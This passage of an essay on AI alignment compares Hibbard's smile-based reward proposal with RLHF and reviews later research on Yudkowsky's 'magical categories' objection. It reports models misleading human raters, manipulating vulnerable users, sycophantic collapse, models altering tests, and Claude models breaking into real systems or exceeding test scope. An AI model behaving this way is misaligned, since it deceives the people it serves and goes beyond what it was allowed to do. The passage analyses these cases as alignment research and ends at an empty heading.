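Since about 2022, companies have trained chatbots with a method that looks a lot like Hibbard's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a network learns to predict their preferences, and the model learns to produce outputs that the network scores highly. The resulting chatbots are useful and mostly well behaved. That alone doesn't refute *Magical Categories*, because Yudkowsky expected an AI rewarded for smiles to work well while it was weak. Experiments that optimize a system harder for human approval are better evidence.

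### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). One robot had to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joints and speeds. The researchers watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip from each pair. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but the resulting backflip was much less elegant, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). This supports Hibbard's view that machines can learn some values from people more easily than people can write them down.

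With a language model, the training usually goes like this:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
3. After collecting many such choices, the developers train another network, called the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what people will choose.
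4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The third step uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted chance that a person will prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other. Each comparison adds an error of −log P, where P is the chance the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. If A leads by one point, the error is 0.31 when the person picks A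 and 1.31 when the person picks B. Training changes the scores to minimise the total error.

In the fourth step, the algorithm tries to maximize

average reward − λ × KL.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new model's answers differ from the original model's. It is the average of log(new probability ÷ original probability) over the answers the new model gives. The number λ sets the price of drifting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known exact solution to this problem, which real training only approximates:

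new probability = original probability × e^(reward ÷ λ) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it isn't. The model might correct the mistake, go along with it, or ignore the question and praise the user lavishly. Raters prefer agreement to correction 73 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores agreement one point higher. Its training data included almost no answers like the praise, and it wrongly gives that answer 5 points.

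| Answer | Reward | Original model | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | 1 | 60% | 46% | 27% | 2% |
| Goes along with it | 2 | 39% | 49% | 48% | 9% |
| Praises the user instead | 5 | 1% | 6% | 25% | 90% |

With a strong penalty, training mainly shifts the model moderately towards what the raters slightly preferred. If the penalty is weak, the reward model's rare error has the larger effect, and with no penalty the model would give only praise.

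A molecular smiley face is an extreme case of such an error, because the original system would almost never produce one. If λ is 1, an output with a one-in-a-billion chance needs about 21 more points than an ordinary answer to become equally common. If λ is 0.1, it needs only about 2 more.

### Hibbard's designs and RLHF

| | Hibbard, 2001 | Hibbard, 2004 | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recogniser learns | Happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language | Who is human and whether they are happy | Which of two outputs people prefer |
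| Whose judgements it uses | Those of the trainers | Those of everyone it currently recognises as human | Those of paid raters, and sometimes of users |
| Whether it is updated | No, engineers wire it in permanently | Yes, continually | Often, as people compare newer outputs |
| What limits the optimizer | No stated limit on how hard it pursues the reward | No stated limit, but long-term happiness counts for more than immediate pleasure | The drift penalty, the length of training, and developers who can retrain the model |

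RLHF is closer to the 2004 version of Hibbard's proposal. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI developed the method together, and DeepMind (2017) said that it separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. Hibbard's two layers of learning did the same. But the 2017 paper cites neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky, and it traces its basic approach to work on robots and preferences from 2012 and 2014.

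RLHF is arguably the same idea, because all three designs train a network to predict how people will react and reward a learner for raising that prediction. Yudkowsky objected to this arrangement whatever the reaction was, since an AI could fake agreement as well as smiles. A reward model that has learned "the better answer" from examples is open to the same objection.

There is also a good case that RLHF is a different idea:

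- The reward model usually starts as a language model, so it has many human concepts before it sees a single comparison. The comparisons only have to pick out the right ones.
- The drift penalty favours outputs the original model might plausibly have produced, and that model learned from human writing.
- People can compare the new outputs as training goes on, so a trick that works in one round can become a labelled mistake in the next.
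- A chatbot that only writes text can't build smiley faces or operate on brains, and its developers can go back to an earlier version.
- Raters judge what the system did. Someone can enjoy an answer and still mark it down for being false, whereas Hibbard's 2001 recogniser would have registered only the enjoyment.

The point about limited power is true of a chatbot but has nothing to do with the training method. It weakens when companies let the same models run programs and act on the internet.

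Continual comparison has better experimental support. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their labels at the start of training instead of throughout it, which is roughly how Hibbard's 2001 design differed from his 2004 one. The results were poor. In the game Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never to win any, so they kept up the same rally endlessly. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the goal. In 2006, Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 version, and this experiment suggests he was right to abandon it.

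### The hand in front of the camera

More labels don't help if the raters are mistaken. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot had to grasp an object. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters approved because the video gave little sense of depth. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge distances.

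The human-level recogniser that Hibbard assumed would not have helped here. Human raters had approved the false grasp, so a recogniser that copied their judgement perfectly would have made the same mistake. The white lines worked by giving the raters better information rather than giving the machine more examples.

The robot moved in various ways, people rewarded the movements that looked right, and it repeated those, with no plan to deceive anyone. The failure was harmless, and somebody who knew the task noticed it. But OpenAI acknowledged that the method is only as good as the evaluators' sense of what looks correct, and people judge this poorly in many of the subjects where they most want help.

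### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimize answers against a reward model before their true quality declines. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimized answers to score well on the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

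They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The change in true quality under best-of-n closely followed the formula

gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when the reward model chooses among about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the most the researchers tried, the gain falls to 0.66. By this formula, it would reach zero at about 24 million answers, and searching further would give worse answers than taking the first one.

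Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. So the problem doesn't come only from Hibbard's choice to make the recogniser a separate part.

Three of the other results bear on the case for RLHF:

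- Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores, so improving the recogniser does help.
- The drift penalty worked like stopping early. For a given amount of drift, the model's answers were no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. They had expected the larger one to do so sooner, as anyone would who believed that a more capable optimizer always makes a flawed goal more dangerous.

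The last result is reassuring, but it compares two small models that wrote only short answers. The experiment also leaves out the mistakes human raters make. The large reward model was right by definition, so the experiment measured only how badly the smaller ones copied it. A reward model that copied human raters perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

### Learning to convince the raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how ordinary training affects human judgement of a model's outputs. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people whether the outputs were correct. The judges had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

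After RLHF, people approved the question-answering model's outputs 6 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and approved programs 14.3 points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. People also became worse at spotting errors. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

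The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. The other model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. Nobody had rewarded either model for misleading people. Both had trained on an automatic stand-in for human judgement, not on these judges' verdicts, and the tricks they learned for exploiting it also worked on real people.

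The models were small by current standards, and judges with more time would have caught more of the errors. Still, the result is a written version of the false grasp, and it has no remedy as simple as the white lines. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

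In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied models trained directly on feedback from users, whom they simulated. Some users rewarded harmful answers, such as encouragement to give in to an addiction. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to such manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly have revealed the problem. Filtering the training data with another model sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

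The flaw Hibbard admitted in 2012 was that an AI would make people easier to satisfy. The model in this experiment instead found users who were already easy to satisfy. Because those users were programs, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do this with real people, but it does show that the training method can produce this behavior.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

The best-known side effect of training on approval is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them over a correct one, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score agreement highly.

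Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes a language model more sycophantic. Training increases agreement with false beliefs if the original model's agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(reward ÷ λ) than its correcting ones. In the Great Wall example, a one-point advantage for agreement helps cut the share of corrections from 60 to 27 per cent when λ is 1. If the original model always corrected the mistake, training would have no agreement to amplify. Reward gaps in favour of agreement were common in their experiments.

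One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was originally. Yudkowsky thought designers would keep adding exceptions like this forever. This one can work because researchers already know about sycophancy and can measure it.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because the question "Which response is better?" doesn't separate being right from being agreeable. That claim is too strong, since a rater who looks up the facts will mark the agreeable answer down, and enough such raters would give correction the higher reward. The argument is more convincing for questions that raters can't check.

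OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Trials with users had gone well. A few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

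This is the closest anyone has come to trying the smiles proposal on a large scale. The training signal came from ordinary people who were pleased at that moment, and the model learned to please them. Hibbard anticipated part of the trouble by giving long-term happiness more weight than immediate pleasure, and Shapira and colleagues note that public accounts attribute such episodes to placing too much weight on short-term preferences. But the update ended differently from anything in the essays, because users complained and the company restored the old model, which the updated model had no means of resisting.

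OpenAI later trained its next major model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes that the GPT-5 system card describes a reward signal aimed at sycophancy.

### Where the habit comes from

Human feedback isn't the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. It measures how far a suggestion moves a model separately from how confident the model was to begin with. If a suggestion cuts the right answer's lead over the wrong one by two points, a model that started with a three-point lead keeps its answer, while one that started with a one-point lead changes it, even though the suggestion moved both equally.

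They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins:

- Models that had only learned to predict text already gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source.
- Those models mostly kept their answer when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave in more often.

Deferring to a professor is often sensible, and the models presumably picked up the habit from human writing. Pretraining therefore gives a reward model some unwelcome human habits along with human concepts. Models trained only on example answers already tended to give in, before any training on human preferences, so it is hard to blame RLHF alone. When the user suggested a particular alternative, most of the further-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones,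 which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

### How sycophantic were models in 2026?

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in long arguments. Another AI played a user who firmly believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and made a new argument every turn. In other conversations, the user took a stereotype for granted. A model "collapsed" if it eventually stated the false belief or the stereotype as a general truth.

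| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2 to 8 per cent of cases in which a model didn't give the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, including its own, and a human checker agreed with its verdicts 88 per cent of the time. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the test measures how models behave under unusual pressure. Even so, a quarter to a half of the false beliefs prevailed within five turns.

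Where the researchers could read a model's private reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed, so many of these failures did not come from a lack of knowledge. Like o3 when it cheated, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the right answer in the conversation about traffic lights but did not act on it. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, which the reply left out.

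Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. In a small open model, Olmo 3, the version trained to reason at length gave in to 62 per cent of the stereotypes, compared with 44 per cent for the ordinary version. Appeals to emotion were the most effective tactic, weakening the model's position in 44 per cent of the turns that used them.

### Putting the goal in writing

Developers have since come to rely less on raters' immediate reactions. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which uses a list of written principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, and is then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices are used to train a reward model, so the formulas stay the same, but an AI replaces some of the human raters.

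The principles have become longer and more general. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that sets a few absolute prohibitions, otherwise relies mainly on judgement, and gives reasons for its guidance. It generally uses words like "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean. OpenAI made a similar change in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

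Both documents depend on words of the kind Yudkowsky called magical categories. "Care" is no more clearly defined than "happiness", and a disagreement about what it requires in a new case would depend on the values of the people arguing. In that sense, developers still rely on a magical category, but they now specify it with words instead of examples.

But the model now interpreting the words has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A written principle with reasons attached, unlike the labelled pictures from ancient Greece, gives the model something to apply to cases the principle's writers never imagined, and people can read it beforehand and object. Yudkowsky said that a solution would have to go beyond labelled examples and human-written definitions. A text that a model interprets using everything it has read is a bit of both, and he didn't consider that combination in his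 essay.

Written principles give much less protection against over-optimization. An AI that grades answers for honesty is still a recogniser, and a model in training can learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly scores high. The table about the Great Wall would look the same if an AI had awarded the 5 points for praise. The grader may also share the weaknesses of the model it grades, since both learned from similar text.

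### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can often train models on mathematics and programming without relying on human opinion. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a program passes or fails its tests, so a model can't earn reward by flattering someone. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours wrong answers, the cause is a faulty check rather than people's preferences.

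The check has to be complete, though. In the programming part of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, an automatic check rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. The model learned to write programs that often passed simple tests but were still wrong, and people who judged programs by writing simple tests accepted more of the wrong ones. METR found that newer models have also cheated on automatic checks by altering the tests.

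More thorough tests can fix a flawed reward for programming because programmers largely agree on what a program should do. Nobody can write such tests for whether a person is happy or an answer is kind, so developers still have to rely on people's judgements or on a model that imitates them.

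## Do language models that understand human values refute the essays?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could discuss moral dilemmas sensibly and usually did what people meant, even when they phrased their requests badly. Some critics concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong, because his stories seemed to be about machines that misunderstand a wish. His defenders answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and had doubted only that it would care. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, made a more careful criticism.

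### What Barnett argued

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, agreed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues never thought an AI would fail to understand human values. His criticism concerned value identification, which he distinguished from both understanding and caring:

- Understanding means that the information about human values is somewhere inside the machine. The machine might still lie about it or stay silent.
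- Value identification means that people have a function they can consult, which tells them how good any outcome is. In principle they could connect it to a maximizer.
- Caring means that the machine acts to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky's institute had thought that value identification and getting an AI to care were both hard, and that value identification was hard mainly because of the complexity of value. GPT-4 could identify good outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, in words that anyone could read and check. Barnett therefore thought that value identification had turned out easier than the institute expected, and that its researchers should be somewhat more hopeful about AI in general. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and said in the comments that he was unsure how hard it would be to make an AI care.

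Barnett based his historical claim partly on a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues. Soares discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also reread a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, another colleague, about a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. The genie cares intensely about the goal its makers wrote down, so their first mistake was to write the wrong goal.

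Barnett guessed that the institute had expected machines to master language only just before they surpassed humans, which would be too late to help. Some evidence supports this. Bensinger had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

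### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought, at any point since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard problem was getting anything at all into an AI's preferences, as opposed to its predictions, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because so much has to go in. He compared GPT-4's grasp of ethics to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need good bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect one.

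Barnett complained that Yudkowsky had refuted a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned. He was right about the opening of Yudkowsky's reply, but Yudkowsky's point about ball bearings does address his argument. If getting an AI to care about human values is nearly the whole problem, even a perfect function for rating outcomes would not make the problem much easier.

One commenter, trying to state what was left of the disagreement, said that complex values used to mean designers had to convey an enormous amount of information, but now they could write a very short program that asks GPT what is good. Bensinger answered that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. Other readers objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and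 judge every step.

Bensinger was right that a short program is no achievement in itself. He also asked for a specific way to use GPT-4 to make progress, and developers already had one in constitutional AI, where an AI judge supplies far more judgements than anyone could collect from strangers by phone. But as with any recogniser, a learner trained to satisfy the judge can find outputs that it wrongly approves.

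Evan Hubinger raised a different objection, that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones, so only the right goal's simplicity relative to the alternatives matters. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify "what people would approve of on reflection" and 25 bits to specify "whatever earns a high score in training", and that training favours simpler goals by a factor of two for each bit. Training is then 2^5 = 32 times as likely to produce the second goal as the first. If a better model of the world cuts the two figures to 12 and 7 bits, the second goal is still 32 times as likely.

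This is a good reason not to infer a model's goals from its knowledge, but it doesn't show that the wrong goal is simpler than the right one. Nobody has measured the complexity of either goal, and the right one might be simpler.

Soares's reply bears most directly on value identification. He counted the choice of what to optimize as less than a fifth of the whole problem, and he denied that GPT-4 had solved even that part. He wrote that it is easy to know whom to call when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, and that the hard part is finding concepts that remain good when something optimizes for them very strongly. He didn't think ordinary people could do this directly either, but he thought careful people might do it indirectly, by telling a machine to work out what they would decide after long thought.

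Barnett asked for a prediction of something that people could do but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect upcoming models to invent an indirect proposal like Yudkowsky's. He called this only a loose test of the ability he had in mind, so it is hard to tell what evidence would have changed his view.

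### Two meanings of "human values"

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thought the two sides of the discussion meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation. Yudkowsky and his colleagues meant what people would value after ideal reflection, as in his procedure for extrapolating their wishes. Anyone can learn the first by asking GPT-4 or a passer-by. Byrnes thought finding the second would require new moral ideas, which are about as hard to produce as new scientific ones, and that this was far beyond GPT-4. He also wasn't sure the second meaning was coherent.

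The difference matters most when people's present opinions are wrong. A model trained only on European writing from 1700 could have reported accurately that most writers accepted slavery. That report would have described what they valued in the first sense, but giving a superintelligence those values as its goal would have been disastrous.

Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky's full ambition in 2008 required the second meaning. But the institute had later recommended starting with an AI that performs one limited task, such as curing cancer without killing patients, and had said that even specifying such a task safely was difficult. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that by alignment he meant something as modest as an AI that almost certainly wouldn't kill everybody, and ordinary moral judgement is enough to recognise that killing everybody is bad.

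People on Yudkowsky's side disagreed about how much this mattered. One commenter argued that an AI needs far better judgement than a human's, since a good neighbour might make a terrible absolute ruler. Bensinger didn't think this was the crux. He said he would be satisfied with an AI that built the technology for copying human brains into computers and then switched itself off, which wouldn't require it to solve any moral philosophy. He thought even that modest goal required a lot of information, and that nobody knew how to get it reliably into a machine's preferences.

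### What the early texts support

Barnett drew mostly on material from after 2008, so his historical claim needs testing against the essays. The sentence that best supports him is in *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky calls the real problem of Friendly AI "one of communication" and gives the boundary of "good" as an example of what designers must transmit. This is the problem of value identification. If Yudkowsky had thought the only difficulty was making an AI care about human values, he would have had no reason to spend most of the essay on smiles, tanks and training data.

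The same passage also supports Byrnes's interpretation. Yudkowsky goes on to say that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue at length to settle them. A model that repeats people's present opinions can't provide answers they haven't yet reached.

The AI that wires people's faces into smiles is better evidence for Yudkowsky's defenders. It learns exactly the concept its designer taught and still causes a disaster, so a failure to learn can't explain the outcome. But Barnett can also use this example, because the designer chose "smile" when he should have chosen something much closer to "good".

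The 2006 emails are harder for Barnett to use. In them, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that an AI has no separate reader to object to its code, which is the argument about caring, made two years before *Magical Categories*. Yudkowsky's comment about learning morality by observation, posted under that essay, also suggests he didn't think ordinary human opinion was especially hard to obtain.

Both sides cite *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* most often. In the note he added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand human values. He said its point was about what an AI would have to want.

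The note is right about the main point. The Outcome Pump doesn't understand anything, so its failures cannot illustrate a failure to understand. The note is less convincing as a reply to Barnett, who had not made the claim it rejects. The essay describes the missing information as "all the judgments you would make", which sounds much more like a person's ordinary opinions than the result of ideal reflection. Those are roughly the judgements GPT-4 can imitate. But people have no settled judgement to imitate on several of the essay's hard cases, which include Terri Schiavo and the value of a chimpanzee.

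Reviewing Barnett's post a year later, one reader thought it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI, and said that many people, including the reviewer, had changed their minds between 2007 and 2023. The reviewer recalled that in 2007 they had thought it impossible to safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form, because only a superintelligence could do it and it would kill them first. That seems a fair description of what changed.

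Barnett is therefore right that the essays treat value identification as a serious difficulty, and that machines learned to report ordinary moral opinion sooner and more safely than the essays led readers to expect. His argument is weaker when he treats this as most of the difficulty they described, because Yudkowsky wanted a boundary that would hold in cases nobody had imagined, even with a machine searching for exceptions.

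### How good is the models' moral judgement?

Barnett's estimate that models judge about as well as ordinary people has held up for everyday cases. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, although some of the scenarios may have been in its training data. In a 2025 study led by Dillion, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in *The New York Times*.

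High ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because they measure whether people like the advice. Wen and colleagues found that training can raise people's approval of a model's answers without improving the answers much.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder looked for mistakes that ratings would miss. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), they found that models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. For example, a model that answers "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when asked whether to stay silent, has advised against both options. A function that rates outcomes shouldn't depend on the wording of the request, and a maximizer could exploit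 the difference by choosing the more favourable wording.

### What happens when something searches for a high rating

Even a judge that almost never errs can be unsafe to maximize. Suppose a model agrees with careful people about nearly every plan, but on one plan in a million it rates something terrible above every good plan. The more plans a machine checks, the likelier it is to find one of these mistakes and choose it:

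| Plans the machine checks | Chance that it chooses a terrible one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

A person who asks the model about a few plans will probably never see the problem. The table would be the same for a human judge with the same error rate, which is why Soares didn't accept human-level judgement as good enough. The table assumes that the machine always takes the highest-rated plan and that the errors are extreme. If the errors are small or the machine searches fewer plans, ordinary judgement may be adequate.

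Language models used as judges do make extreme errors. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues studied models that judged whether an answer matched a correct reference answer. Some accepted a single colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. The researchers noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings, because the judge rewarded them.

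An empty phrase that earns full marks closely resembles the molecular smiley face. The judge model could have explained that a colon is not an answer, but it rewarded one anyway. The researchers removed nearly all of this weakness by training a new judge on empty answers labelled as wrong. They could do this because the error was obvious once they looked. The experiment used questions with known answers, and an error about what makes a good life would be much harder to recognise.

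### Saying what is good and doing it

One commenter asked Yudkowsky how he knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. The commenter thought that the way training had changed the model's behavior was evidence about its motives. Another replied that "predictor" describes only the form of a model's output, a probability for each possible next word, and not the process that produces it. Nobody in the discussion had a test that would settle the question. Models' behavior is easier to observe than their motives, and there is much more of it to observe now that companies use models as agents.

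A year after his post, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his view in terms of how models behave. He said that people who worried about AI around 2015 had expected a machine to rigidly pursue a flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This version is easier to test than the original, and it is true of most ordinary use. One exception is o3, which cheated on METR's tests and, when asked, answered that this wasn't what the user wanted.

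Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious exceptions in four cases where Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

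Four cases are a tiny share of so many records, but most of the records probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar. The false instruction also matters, because attacking a company it believed was imaginary doesn't show that the model would knowingly attack a real one. Still, a careful person might have noticed that the company was real and stopped.

People disagreed about how to interpret the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected to the company telling Congress that the faulty setup explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later backed away from that statement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

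Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21 per cent), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. A faulty setup does not explain this, because the testers gave the model internet access deliberately.

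In 2023 Barnett did not expect AIs in the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at any functionally similar task. The Mythos 5 runs look like such a failure, since the model pursued a stated goal at the expense of people the instruction didn't mention. But the runs came from a test in which the model was told to attack something, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in an office. They do show that a model able to discuss other people's rights at length may not respect them while carrying out a task.

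### Narrow training, broad changes

The experiments that bear most directly on how a model's values are connected began with *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics or politics. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

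Two comparisons help to explain the result. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, since writing it then did not deceive the user. Training on insecure code that the user had not asked for apparently taught the model to be the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, and this carried over to other contexts. Permission to cheat similarly changes what models learn from cheating.

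Yudkowsky wrote on social media that he wouldn't have predicted this result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that training had tied all the good things together in the model, so that pushing it towards bad code also pushed it towards evil in general. This supports Barnett's side, because if a model has something like a single internal distinction between good and bad conduct, developers don't have to teach each value separately. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that had changed in this way.

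The experiments also support the view that understanding human values doesn't ensure good conduct. Training on a few thousand examples of code, an unrelated subject, changed how GPT-4o behaved but probably didn't erase what it knew about human morality. If so little training can reverse a model's values by accident, its earlier good behaviour was not very firmly fixed.

Later work suggests that narrow training does not simply switch a model from good to evil. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour is broad but much worse on some questions than others. The model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helped to predict how well it would answer that question afterwards, so the variation comes partly from the original model.

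They also varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but found no strong examples. This suggests that training on such data naturally produces the broad change, at least with the methods they tried. The inductive bias here favoured a human concept, something like "bad assistant", over the narrower rule that the examples illustrated.

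*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns against measuring the effect with one number. Two models can give bad answers equally often but misbehave in different ways, and a model that training has made less capable may look malicious. The study therefore compares each altered model with one given similar but harmless training, checks whether the altered model has lost ability, and counts only misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. It covers eight open models and thirteen training datasets.

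None of these altered models much resembles a smile-maximizer. They give hostile answers to some questions and ordinary answers to others, with no sign of a single goal behind all the answers. The essays don't describe this kind of failure, in which a model changes from one recognisably human character to another.

### What an outside review concluded

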